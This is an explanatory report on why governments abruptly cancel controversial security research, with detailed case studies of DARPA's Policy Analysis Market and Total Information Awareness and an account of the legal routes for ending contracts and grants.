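# Why controversial government security research programs get abruptly cancelled

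## What counts as an abrupt cancellation, and who can order one?

Governments pay for research meant to protect the public from terrorism, epidemics and other large dangers. Some of it alarms the public, and officials have at times stopped a program within days or months of an outcry while similar work continued elsewhere.

Cancellations vary widely in speed and result. In July 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, dropped the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market for forecasting events in the Middle East, one day after two senators denounced it. That same year, Congress needed months of votes to cut off Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to detect terrorist plots by searching large collections of personal records. In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make pathogens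 more dangerous, then reopened it in 2017 and restricted it again in 2025. Much of the difference depends on who had the power to stop the work and what steps the law required.

### The research in dispute

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance of the event at roughly 30 percent, so the price serves as a forecast. Even as it withdrew from its own project, DARPA said in *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) that such markets had predicted election results well, often better than experts.

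Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or infect new hosts. It can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's guide to the 2025 restrictions. The dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping make a weapon. Testers typically give the model a realistic task, often with its safeguards switched off, and record how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run such tests for their governments.

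All of this work is meant to protect people, but it requires doing something that looks harmful at first sight, such as taking bets on violence or strengthening a virus. Defending it therefore takes longer than denouncing it, which a critic can do in a sentence.

### Where the definition draws the line

An abrupt cancellation is a decision, made soon after public controversy, to end or freeze a program before it was due to finish. The term excludes programs that expire because their contracts aren't renewed, programs that sponsors stop because the trials went badly, and programs that lose money along with others in a routine budget cut.

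Real cases are harder to classify because officials seldom give the outcry as their only reason. DARPA's director cited two practical doubts about FutureMAP, the program behind the Policy Analysis Market. One was whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks, and the other was whether adversaries could manipulate the prices. But the director also described reconsidering those doubts "in light of the recent concerns surrounding the program". A fair test is whether anything besides the controversy had changed since officials last agreed to fund the program. FutureMAP counts as an abrupt cancellation by that test, because both doubts concern its basic design and could have been raised without any new results.

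The definition does not depend on whether a program deserved to survive. Public attention sometimes exposes a real defect that the sponsors missed, and an abrupt cancellation can then be the right decision.

### Ended, paused, moved or weakened

News reports may call a program "cancelled" when officials have done any of several different things. They may have ended the work outright, or announced a pause until they finish a review or write a new policy. They may also have moved the work to another agency, sometimes out of public view, or kept it going with less money, a narrower task or fewer powers.

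A single decision can produce several of these at once. The law printed in the Congressional Record as part of *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) banned spending on Total Information Awareness. Negotiators from the two chambers directed the DARPA office behind the program to close immediately, but named four of its research projects that could stay at DARPA. The law also exempted a set of counterterrorism analysis tools, which were paid for from the foreign intelligence budget and described in a classified annex. Agencies could use those tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

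Pauses are also hard to classify because a laboratory that cannot pay its staff for a year may have no project left to resume, whatever officials intended.

### How the money reaches researchers

The US Congress creates a research program by law and votes the money for it. An agency such as DARPA or the National Institutes of Health (NIH) then chooses who will do the work and signs a contract or awards a grant. With a contract, the government buys a product or service for its own use. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, often a project the researchers proposed themselves.

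Congress and the agency can each set conditions on an award. The Congressional Research Service, in *Litigation Over the Trump Administration’s Grant Terminations* (2026), explains that some laws state little more than a program's general purpose, while others set out who may apply, how the agency must judge results and when it may end an award. The agency can add its own terms if they fit the statute and the Constitution. Congress also requires slow procedures for particular accusations. To cut off a university's funding for racial discrimination, for instance, an agency must give notice, seek voluntary compliance, offer a trial-like hearing, report to Congress and wait 30 days.

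Early-stage research has little of this protection. Congress rarely names an exploratory project in a statute, so the agency that chose it can usually drop it and spend the money on something else. The sums are small, and the awards often come in phases, so the sponsor has regular chances to end the work. The public doesn't yet rely on the results, so few people outside the project will protest. FutureMAP fits this pattern. DARPA called it "a small program", the contract at stake came from a funding program for small businesses, and the director announced without a vote that the resources would go to "other more fruitful pursuits".

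### The ways to stop a program

The fastest legal tool is termination for convenience, the US government's right to end a contract when the contractor is not at fault. Work stops on the date given in the contracting officer's notice. The contractor can generally recover its costs and a reasonable profit on work already done, but not profit on the cancelled work. DARPA ended the FutureMAP contract this way on 29 July 2003, "effective immediately". A contractor can sue, but courts seldom side with one that cannot show bad faith or an abuse of discretion. The usual remedy is money, so the program resumes only if an agency decides to fund it again.

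Defunding, a legislature's refusal to pay for a program, is much slower because it needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. But it can also reach much further. The 2003 ban covered money from "this or any other Act", any successor to Total Information Awareness, and every federal department. Outside the intelligence exemption, officials could not revive the program under a new name or with another agency's budget. Congress can undo such a ban only by passing a new law or letting the old provision lapse.

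A president can act within days by executive order, but the order usually takes effect only when agencies issue instructions to the people they fund. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes one example. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered new guidance to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Two days later NIH stopped taking applications for such work and told its grantees to identify projects they might have to halt. Experiments already under way would not be suspended until the guidance was issued, and by 9 May no other agency had issued instructions. The order also displaced an oversight policy that was due to take effect the next day and that universities had already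 prepared for. Another order can reverse these changes just as quickly, and a court can block an agency that exceeds its legal powers.

Sometimes an agency head or minister orders the cancellation. In August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 vaccine projects that used mRNA technology, worth nearly $500 million. Research!America's *Timeline of Administration Actions* (2026), a log kept by an advocacy group for medical research, lists that decision. It also lists a less publicized one from the same month, in which the health research agency ARPA-H abruptly shut several programs, including one on hospital cybersecurity, according to staff who spoke to Politico. British ministers have a similar power over units in their own departments. The same official, or a successor, can restore the work, and those affected may go to court before the decision takes full effect.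 Researchers sued in November 2026 over a National Science Foundation (NSF) plan to phase out an office that funds 64% of US social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*.

Researchers can also pause their own work. In January 2012, influenza scientists announced a voluntary pause on some experiments. They planned it for 60 days but kept to it for about a year. A voluntary pause can begin as soon as the main laboratories agree, but they can end it whenever they choose, and nobody can compel a laboratory to join.

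### What the 2025 grant terminations changed

Grantees used to have more security than contractors, largely by custom. Terminations of active NIH grants had been "exceedingly rare" for decades, according to *NIH Grants Termination*, a page by CSPI, an advocacy group that regards the recent terminations as unlawful. That changed in 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to end grants tied to diversity, equity and inclusion and to other disfavoured topics. The agencies did so in bulk, often by form letter. NSF alone moved to cancel more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, according to Research!America.

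Most of these terminations are not abrupt cancellations as defined above, because agencies ended grants across whole categories of research after a change of president, not in response to an outcry over a particular project. They matter here because the resulting lawsuits have tested how easily the government can drop any grantee, including one whose work has become an embarrassment.

The main government-wide rule on grants lets an agency and a grantee end an award by agreement, lets the grantee withdraw, and lets the agency end the award if the grantee breaks its terms. The White House budget office added another ground in 2020 and revised it in 2024. It lets an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Read broadly, that clause gives agencies something close to termination for convenience.

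In June 2025, a federal judge ruled for researchers, holding that NIH's terminations were "void and illegal", as Waldman reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (2025). But Supreme Court emergency orders in April and August 2025 shifted the dispute to which court could hear such cases. Ordinary district courts can set aside an unlawful agency decision. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims for money against the government, has no general power to issue injunctions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote in the August case, concluded that a district court could probably review NIH's written guidance, but that a demand to restore terminated grants belonged in the claims court. Grantees may also have to bring the two claims one after the other, because the claims court cannot take a case while another court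 is hearing one on substantially the same facts.

This is a serious loss for working scientists because a project needs its money while the staff are still there, and damages may come long after they have left. The split also gives agencies a reason to put less in writing, since a policy document is easier to challenge than many individual letters. At a hearing in September 2026, appeal judges in Boston repeatedly suggested that the administration had deliberately withheld written guidance before it began closing programs, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts*.

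Grantees have had more success with constitutional claims. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by ending University of California researchers' grants to suppress views it disliked (Bloomberg Government, *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional*, 2026). In the same decision, *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the court ruled against researchers who had argued only that the form letters broke administrative law, because that claim belonged in the other court. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026), with no written opinion or noted dissent (The Dispute Index, *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts*, 2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not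 extend it nationwide.

Harvard has relied on a similar argument to defend a 2025 order restoring nearly $2.7 billion in research grants. The government replied in October 2026 that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the claims court, and three appeal judges seemed sceptical, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The First Amendment might not help a security program much, since a sponsor who drops a project because voters find the method repellent can plausibly deny punishing anyone's opinion.

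Challenging the priorities clause itself may be more useful. On 17 July 2026 Judge Indira Talwani ruled for a coalition of states that the administration could not use the clause to justify its cuts, in part because conditions on federal money must be unambiguous. Government lawyers had objected that the states' suit would not "restore a single grant", as Casey reported in *Trump officials were trying to use a Biden rule to gut billions* (2026). The law firm Feldesman, in *Court Ruling Limits Agencies’ Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities* (2026), read the decision as barring agencies from revoking a grant over priorities they adopted after awarding it, and expected an appeal. If the ruling survives, an agency will need more than a change in priorities to cancel a risky study it has already funded.

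The administration is meanwhile trying to make grants easier to end. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a regulation that would widen agencies' discretion to end grants and narrow the right to appeal. *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (Nonprofit Brief, 2026) explains that Congress blocked the regulation until 11 December in a stopgap spending law, though agencies can still terminate grants under existing terms. In August the Education Department proposed a rule that would let it end grants "for convenience" (Modan, *Education Department proposal would make it easier to end grants*, 2026). As of early December 2026, grantees have some new protection in the courts, but the protection from Congress expires within days. Research contractors have gained no comparable protection, and the government can still end their work for convenience, as DARPA did in 2003.

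## Why was the Policy Analysis Market cancelled in a day?

DARPA could cancel the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) in a day because it was a small contract that few officials knew about and none had much reason to defend. The DARPA office in charge of it had already lost the Senate's trust over Total Information Awareness. Once two senators found a sample bet about an assassination on the project's website, keeping the market would have hurt the Pentagon far more than cancelling it.

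### What the team was building

The project began in 2000, when Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to fund work on prediction markets. Such markets had already done well at forecasting elections, printer sales and the weather. DARPA wanted to know whether they would work on its own problems, and in 2001 it chose two small firms to test this. One of them, Net Exchange, designed PAM with help from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, as Hanson recounts in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

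The team planned to cover Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. They would also forecast wider figures, including US economic output, world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. This required about a hundred base markets, each on a single quantity. The team had wanted to cover more of the world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit, which was to judge each country's instability afterwards, charged too much.

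The team also intended to add contracts on specific events, such as US recognition of Palestine, as situations arose, according to *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004), an assessment by a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School.

The stakes were tiny. Hanson puts the limit at a few tens of dollars per bet, while Looney gives $100. The government would also fund a market maker, a trader always ready to buy or sell, so that people could bet even when nobody else would take the other side. Such a market maker loses money on average to well-informed traders, and the team budgeted $50,000 for those losses, which were in effect what the government would pay for the information.

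Registration was to open on 1 August 2003 for 100 testers, each of whom would get $100 from the project to bet. They would start trading on 1 September, and the public would join on 1 January 2004. The website listed a more ambitious timetable, with live trading from 1 October and 10,000 traders by January.

### What a conditional price would tell an analyst

PAM's main innovation was to let people bet on combinations of events. Looney reproduces an example from the website, which paired the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy with the survival of the Iraqi regime after a month of war. Each price inside the table below is for a contract that pays $1 if the events in both its row and its column happen.

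| | Iraqi regime persists | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The total for Jordan gives a 35 percent chance of overthrow, and the combined prices show how that chance depends on Iraq. To find the chance of overthrow if the Iraqi regime persists, an analyst divides the price of both events happening by the price of the regime persisting, which gives 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If the regime falls, the same calculation gives 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. These hypothetical traders think the king is six times as likely to lose the throne if the Iraqi regime persists as if it falls. An analyst who then learned that the Iraqi army was holding out would know to look at Jordan next.

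Traders could also bet on the conditional forecast directly. A trader might pay 60 cents for a contract on the king's overthrow that applied only if the Iraqi regime persisted. In that case, the contract would pay $1 if the king was overthrown and nothing if he stayed. If the regime fell, the trader would get the 60 cents back.

The team hoped to use such prices to forecast the effects of US policy, such as what would happen to Saudi Arabia if American troops left. This is harder because conditional prices do not separate correlation from causation, as the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out. For example, anger at the United States across the region might both strengthen Iraqi resistance and endanger the Jordanian king. The prices in the table would then be correct, but shortening the war might do little to protect the king.

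### How the design performed in tests

Combined bets create a practical problem because each extra yes-or-no event doubles the number of possible combinations. Eight events produce 256 combinations, whose prices must add up to $1, so traders have 255 independent prices to set. An ordinary market would need buyers and sellers for each one.

In the project's first trial, at the end of its first phase, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades in total over a few days. Hanson calls this "a serious failure".

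Net Exchange then ran laboratory experiments on other designs. John Ledyard, the Caltech professor who founded the firm, describes them in a chapter of *Information Markets*, edited by Hahn and Tetlock (2006). In the harder version, six traders forecast eight partly related events. The experimenters drew a sample of outcomes and showed each trader a different part of it. Because the experimenters had the whole sample, they could calculate the best possible forecast and measure how far each method fell short. The six traders set all 255 prices in five minutes according to Hanson, or twelve according to Ledyard.

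Ordinary markets, with one market per event, did worse than individuals working alone. Ledyard concluded that asking one randomly chosen participant for an opinion would work better. Hanson reports that an automated market maker for combined bets was the most accurate method, and the team spent most of its remaining contract building a full-scale version.

These results suggest that the new design could work with few traders and many prices. But the experimenters had given the traders relevant information, and nobody knew whether members of the public would bring such information to a market on Syria or Jordan. Hanson says the team also worried about attracting enough traders for a meaningful test.

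### The events of 28 and 29 July 2003

On the morning of Monday 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, both Democrats, called a press conference as part of a joint campaign against government waste. According to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan read out sample contracts from the website, including "Arafat assassinated", "North Korea missile attack" and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. He called the plan "unbelievably stupid", and Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". They had written to the Pentagon demanding that it stop the plan, and said they would try to cut off the funding if it didn't. Wyden told reporters that they were relying "on the Web site alone", and complained that DARPA had never answered an earlier request for details.

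Dorgan repeated the criticism on the Senate floor the same day. In the speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *DARPA and the Futures Market* (Dorgan, 2003), he added a biological attack on Israel to the list of possible bets.

The project's own people had supplied these examples. Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, had put the Arafat and North Korea contracts in the faint background of a sample screen as colourful illustrations of what the miscellaneous markets might cover. In a report to Congress, DARPA had used the example of a biological attack on Israel to explain FutureMAP, PAM's parent program.

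ABC News ran the story that evening, and most of the big national newspapers had it by morning. In *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, the political scientists Meirowitz and Tucker (2004) place the newspapers' denunciations between the press conference and the official cancellation later on 29 July. Hanson complains that in the meantime nobody in Congress asked whether the accusations were correct or whether the team could cut the offending parts, and that DARPA "said nothing". The last point seems to be wrong, because a wire report in the Southeast Missourian (2003) mentions DARPA statements on both days. They defended the accuracy of markets, which did not answer the complaint about betting on assassinations.

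Accounts also differ on who announced the cancellation. Hanson credits the secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, but the time-stamped headlines in Hanson's list, *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, name others. At 11:26 a.m. Washington time on 29 July, Dow Jones attributed the news to the chairman of a Senate panel, evidently John Warner, a Virginia Republican who had contacted the Pentagon about the project. At 12:19 p.m. Reuters attributed it to Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense. Wolfowitz told senators at a hearing that day, "I share your shock at this kind of program", though he also praised the office behind it as "brilliantly imaginative". DARPA's director, Tony Tether, then formally withdrew the agency from FutureMAP. The first headline quoting Rumsfeld dates from the following evening. Rumsfeld may well have approved the decision, but Warner made it public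 and Wolfowitz confirmed it.

John Poindexter, the retired admiral who headed the DARPA office, did not leave the next day either, contrary to Hanson's account. A Pentagon spokesman said after the cancellation that Poindexter "continues to serve in DARPA". Officials said on 31 July that he would resign, and an Agence France-Presse headline of 13 August still described his departure as upcoming. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future*, written that month, also described him as a DARPA employee. By then a commercial betting site was taking wagers on whether he would stay until the end of August.

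### The money spent and the money requested

News reports often cited a figure of $8 million for the market. This was a budget request for all of FutureMAP ($3 million for 2004 and $5 million for 2005), and DARPA never received the money.

The sums already committed were much smaller. Each of the two original firms received $100,000 for a six-month first phase, and the program planned a two-year second phase worth $750,000. Net Exchange won that award and some interim funding, and Hanson says it had spent about two thirds of the second-phase money. Wyden said at the press conference that DARPA had spent $600,000 on PAM and would spend another $149,000, for a total of $749,000, almost exactly the size of the second-phase award. FutureMAP had also promised $100,000 each to about half a dozen other research teams.

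Cancelling the PAM contract saved a few hundred thousand dollars at most. The day after the press conference, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, described the Pentagon as closing an "$8 million program", but most of that money was for work that Congress had not yet agreed to fund.

### How accurate were the senators' claims?

The senators' most damaging claim was that the government would let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. Hanson says this was false, and Looney agrees that assassinations were not officially on the list of planned markets. Most contracts would have covered broad measures such as economic growth or political stability.

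But the claim that the market would take bets on terrorist attacks had some basis. The design allowed contracts on specific events, and the team had not decided on all of them. DARPA's own cancellation notice described FutureMAP as a project to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". A senator who read the website and DARPA's report to Congress could reasonably have believed that the market would include such bets. In 2006, Hahn and Tetlock, who support prediction markets and published a chapter by Hanson, still wrote that DARPA had planned a market on "where and when terrorists would strike".

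Wyden also warned that terrorists could use the market to raise money, but the betting limits make that implausible. In his example, an assassination contract costs 5 cents and pays $1. A $100 bet at that price would earn a profit of $1,900, and somewhat less in practice because buying would push the price up. Terrorists might have opened many accounts, since the website promised that DARPA would not see traders' identities. Even so, they would have been competing for a $50,000 subsidy and the losses of other small bettors.

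The senators correctly described who could trade under the published plan. The website set no restrictions on participation and gave a target of 10,000 traders. The first trial would have had only 100 testers, but the team intended to open the market to the public.

Wyden told reporters that losing bettors would pay the winners and that, as far as the senators knew, the government would not. Under the actual design, public money would have covered part of the winnings, so his mistake made the project look better than it was by the senators' own standards.

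### Would such a market have been safe and useful?

Economists were divided as well. Robert Shiller of Yale told reporters that the market "might really provide some signals" about the next attack, but that it could also reward attackers and guide them to the most destructive targets. Hahn and Tetlock write that if the government could learn about terrorists' plans from the prices, terrorists could also use them to learn about the government's security plans.

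Looney responds to the worry about profit by arguing that anyone who knows an attack is coming can already bet on it in much larger markets. US stocks fell 4.9 percent after the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, and PAM's winnings would have been trivial compared with what a trader could make from a fall of that size. This argument addresses profit well, but it does little about the leak of information, which would not depend on the size of the bets.

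Manipulation is a more serious concern, because an enemy might willingly lose money to mislead the Pentagon. Net Exchange had studied the problem in the laboratory from the start. In a later experiment, Hanson and colleagues paid some traders to push prices up, and the other traders allowed for the bias. But those manipulators still bore their trading losses, and everyone knew which direction they were pushing prices.

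Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, ran a harder test. Porter had worked on PAM as another of Net Exchange's academic partners. Eight ordinary traders each received a hint about an outcome that was correct two times in three, while other participants watched the trading and made forecasts. The manipulators had plenty of cash, knew the true outcome and were paid only when the forecasters were wrong. They could make the market useless for forecasting, although unaccepted offers to buy and sell remained informative. The experiment deliberately favoured the manipulators, and PAM's limits would have made it hard to spend heavily from one account. Still, the result means that the profit motive alone cannot be relied on to correct prices when an adversary is willing to lose money.

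In the Hahn and Tetlock volume, Hanson argues that PAM should be compared with existing forecasters, who can also lie or be deceived. That seems fair, but the project ended before it could produce evidence of how PAM would have compared with intelligence analysts.

DARPA also had some reason to doubt that people would keep trading. If traders correctly foresee a coup and the rising price leads the government to prevent it, they lose their money and may keep their knowledge to themselves next time. Ledyard's solution is to make the bet conditional on the decision-maker's actions, so that traders get their money back if the government steps in. PAM's combined bets could have done this for public decisions such as a troop withdrawal. The method would be much harder to use for secret counterterrorism operations, because the market could not settle a bet without revealing whether an operation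 had taken place.

Looney doubted that prices would be accurate for the events that worried people most. Supporters of prediction markets liked to cite the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Investors quickly sold shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part, months before the official inquiry finished. When the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investors again sold shares in the owner of the booster business, and the price fell by more than 11 percent. Suspicion later centred on foam from a fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had fallen only about 3 percent. Looney expected PAM to work well on economic and political trends, where many people each know a little, and badly on terrorist attacks, where prices might reflect fear. Looney suggested restricting trading to government analysts and a few invited outsiders.

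The moral objection applied even if the market's forecasts were accurate. Shiller called the idea "morally repugnant", and Wyden said that betting on terrorism was wrong whatever academics thought of its value. Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, an American ally, would feel on learning that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow. The magazine Reason replied that market prices might help leaders prepare for an assassination. That is a reason to want the forecast, but it hardly reduces the insult to the person named in the contract. The team could have avoided much of the offence by ruling out bets on named leaders, which would have removed little from a project mainly about national trends.

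Hanson later went further and defended the kind of market the senators had attacked. He argued that markets might draw out useful information about terrorists' choice of methods and targets, according to *Terrorism Futures*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog (Peter, 2005). Peter found this somewhat plausible but thought markets would be far more useful for other questions, such as how changes in the homeland security budget would affect the harm from terrorism. Hahn and Tetlock thought a terrorism market might have been unworkable, and that it was foolish to start with the hardest case when introducing a new way of making government decisions.

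### Did better-informed journalists like the project more?

Some of the strongest public defences of PAM appeared after it was cancelled. On 31 July the economist Hal Varian published a *New York Times* column headed "A Good Idea With Bad Press", and Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote about the furor in the *Washington Post*. Hanson suspected that this fit a pattern and tested it statistically.

Independent raters scored 396 pieces of coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable (Econlib, 2005). Hanson compared the scores with six signs that a piece was well informed: whether it mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, how long after the outcry it appeared, its length, whether it was news or opinion, the publication's prestige and how often the publication came out. All six predicted a more favourable impression of PAM. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in the blog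 post *terrorism futures*, the model predicted that the friendliest type of article would be solidly favourable: a 2,000-word news story that mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days after the outcry.

The data are useful but do not fully support Hanson's conclusion that public policy had followed the uninformed view. Hanson had worked on the project, and so had many of the people with first-hand knowledge whom reporters might mention. Journalists who interview a project's designers tend to present their side, whether or not the project is any good. The writers who return to a cancelled program months later may also be the ones who think it deserved better. A commenter on the Econlib post offered another explanation, that it takes time to think up a justification for a bad idea.

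The study gives good reason to think that the first day's coverage was unusually hostile. The Pentagon cancelled the market that day, before the more sympathetic articles could have any effect.

### Was the project already doomed?

Even without the press conference, PAM had poor prospects. The Senate's version of the 2004 defense spending bill had already removed all money for Poindexter's office because of privacy concerns about Total Information Awareness. The House version kept the money, and negotiators had not yet settled the difference. Wyden said the press conference was timed to influence them. PAM did not involve searching personal records, but it belonged to an office that the senators wanted to close.

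Some critics doubted that the market would have opened on time anyway. In *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Daniel (2003) pointed out that the website consisted of five static pages two months before trading was due to start. A commenter on Econlib made a similar case to Hanson in 2005. The commenter saw no sign of the arrangements that public betting exchanges need for holding deposits, settling disputes, taxing winnings and deciding who may legally trade. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software in the laboratory, made good progress on the other issues and was a month away from trading with its first 100 users. Net Exchange had built working markets before, but the commenter noted that these mostly served companies buying supplies, which is a much simpler setting than public betting. Hanson's claim is more convincing for the September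 trial than for a public market with 10,000 traders in January.

Congress closed Poindexter's office about two months later, and negotiators spared four projects. PAM would have had difficulty joining them because Wyden and Dorgan opposed it, so its $8 million expansion would probably have been lost even without the outcry. The small trial was more likely to survive, because DARPA had already awarded the money and the testers were due to begin a month before the new budget year. The outcry therefore probably prevented a few weeks of real trading by 100 people, which would have provided the first evidence on whether the idea worked outside a laboratory.

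## How was Total Information Awareness shut down, and what continued?

Congress took eight months to shut down Total Information Awareness (TIA). In January 2003 the Senate voted to make further research conditional on a report about the program's effects on privacy, and in September both chambers passed a law that ended its funding and closed the DARPA office in charge. The law let intelligence agencies keep some of the tools in secret. At least two of the main projects probably continued there under new names, but the research on hiding innocent people's identities ended.

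### How the program was supposed to work

DARPA created the Information Awareness Office, headed by John Poindexter, in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks. The hijackers had left records of their preparations. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) lists flight training by students who cared about level flight but not takeoff or landing, late cash purchases of one-way tickets, foreign bank deposits, and telephone calls that connected the men. None of these was unlawful by itself. Poindexter hoped that software could spot such a combination before an attack.

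DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes the program's method. Experienced analysts would imagine an attack and work out what the attackers would have to do first, such as flying to a possible target to scout it, paying for special training or buying materials for a bomb. Each step would leave a transaction record. Other analysts would then look for that set of records in whatever databases the government could lawfully use, rather than searching for anything that seemed unusual. If they found a match, analysts from several agencies would debate what it meant in a shared online workspace and pass the competing explanations to officials who could act.

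Separate projects were to supply the parts of Total Information Awareness. Genisys would let an analyst query many databases without knowing where each fact was stored. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery would find relationships between people, places and organisations in text such as intelligence messages and news reports. Other teams worked on translating foreign languages, recognising people from a distance by their face or walk, and detecting biological attacks from health records.

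One part of Genisys was meant to protect privacy. Researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) were designing a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between the analyst and a private database, under the control of someone outside the government. An analyst might learn that three people matched a pattern, for example, but would need further permission to see their names. The device would also keep a tamper-proof log of every search. The National Research Council thought the approach had gaps, because protections that work on two separate databases can fail once someone combines the databases, as TIA needed to do.

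### Ten million dollars or 137.5 million?

Officials and critics quoted very different costs because they were counting different things. For fiscal 2003, DARPA budgeted $10 million to join the parts into a single prototype, the only item formally called the TIA system. The office's 16 projects totaled $137.5 million, including that $10 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

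Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon official in charge of acquisition and technology, told reporters in November 2002 that TIA cost $10 million. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, counted $112 million. EPIC's figure is close to the $110.6 million DARPA requested for the eight projects its budget documents tied to TIA. Aldridge's figure was correct for the prototype but left out most of the research the prototype needed to work.

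The privacy work was a small part of this. DARPA's report lists $3.9 million for it in fiscal 2003, compared with $7 million for the rest of Genisys.

### How many innocent people would the search flag?

Terrorists are so rare that even a very accurate search would mostly flag innocent people. The Congressional Research Service illustrated this with a database of a million entries, 5,000 of them belonging to terrorists. It assumed that the software would flag 30 percent of the terrorists and 30 percent of everyone else. Investigators would then have to check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 cases for each one.

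That example is less informative than it looks because the software in it flags terrorists and innocent people at the same rate. This is no better than picking names at random, so the 200 to 1 ratio is the same as in the original database.

We learn more by assuming that the software is good. Suppose it searches records on all 290 million people then living in the United States, of whom 1,000 are terrorists, and flags 99 percent of the terrorists and only 1 percent of everyone else. The table shows the result and the effect of further checks of the same accuracy.

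| | Terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per terrorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 990 | 2,900,000 | 2,900 |
| After two checks | 980 | 29,000 | 30 |
| After three checks | 970 | 290 | 0.3 |

Computer experts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated a similar number of false alarms, about 3 million a year, from a single highly accurate search of the whole population.

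DARPA replied that it had never intended to rely on one search. Analysts would begin with templates drawn from past attacks and captured documents, and would tag a suspect only after several checks. The lower rows of the table show why this could work, but the arithmetic holds only if the errors in each check are independent. A stolen identity, or a file that wrongly merges two people with the same name, could cause errors in every check that uses the same databases.

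DARPA also replied that TIA was research, not a deployed system, so nobody yet knew the error rates. It told Congress in a report that only research could show whether the false alarms would be manageable, and that tests had just begun. It used invented data for those tests. Brian Sharkey, a contractor who had helped Poindexter conceive the program, insisted that "we are not mining data on U.S. citizens", according to Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003). The Department of Defense Inspector General audited the program at the request of three senators and found no privacy violations.

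This is a good answer to the charge that DARPA was already spying on Americans, though Sharkey overstated it. According to the Congressional Research Service, testers at an army site in Virginia were using some of the tools on data about US persons that intelligence agencies already held legally. Research also overlapped with operational use. Nine military and intelligence organisations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), had joined the test network and used it to analyse information from detainees captured in Afghanistan. DARPA's published schedule called for "real-world data and real users" from 2003 onwards.

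### From the first headlines to the Wyden amendment

Poindexter openly described the program at a conference in August 2002, but the controversy began only in November, when the *New York Times* reported on it. Later that month, *Times* columnist William Safire, a conservative who had worked for President Nixon, published a column headed "You Are a Suspect". Safire told readers that every credit card purchase, prescription, website visit and email would go into a "virtual, centralized grand database", in a passage reprinted by Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. He was wrong to say this would happen within weeks, since the project had years of research ahead of it, but DARPA's schedule did include "virtually centralized databases with no practical size limit" by late 2005.

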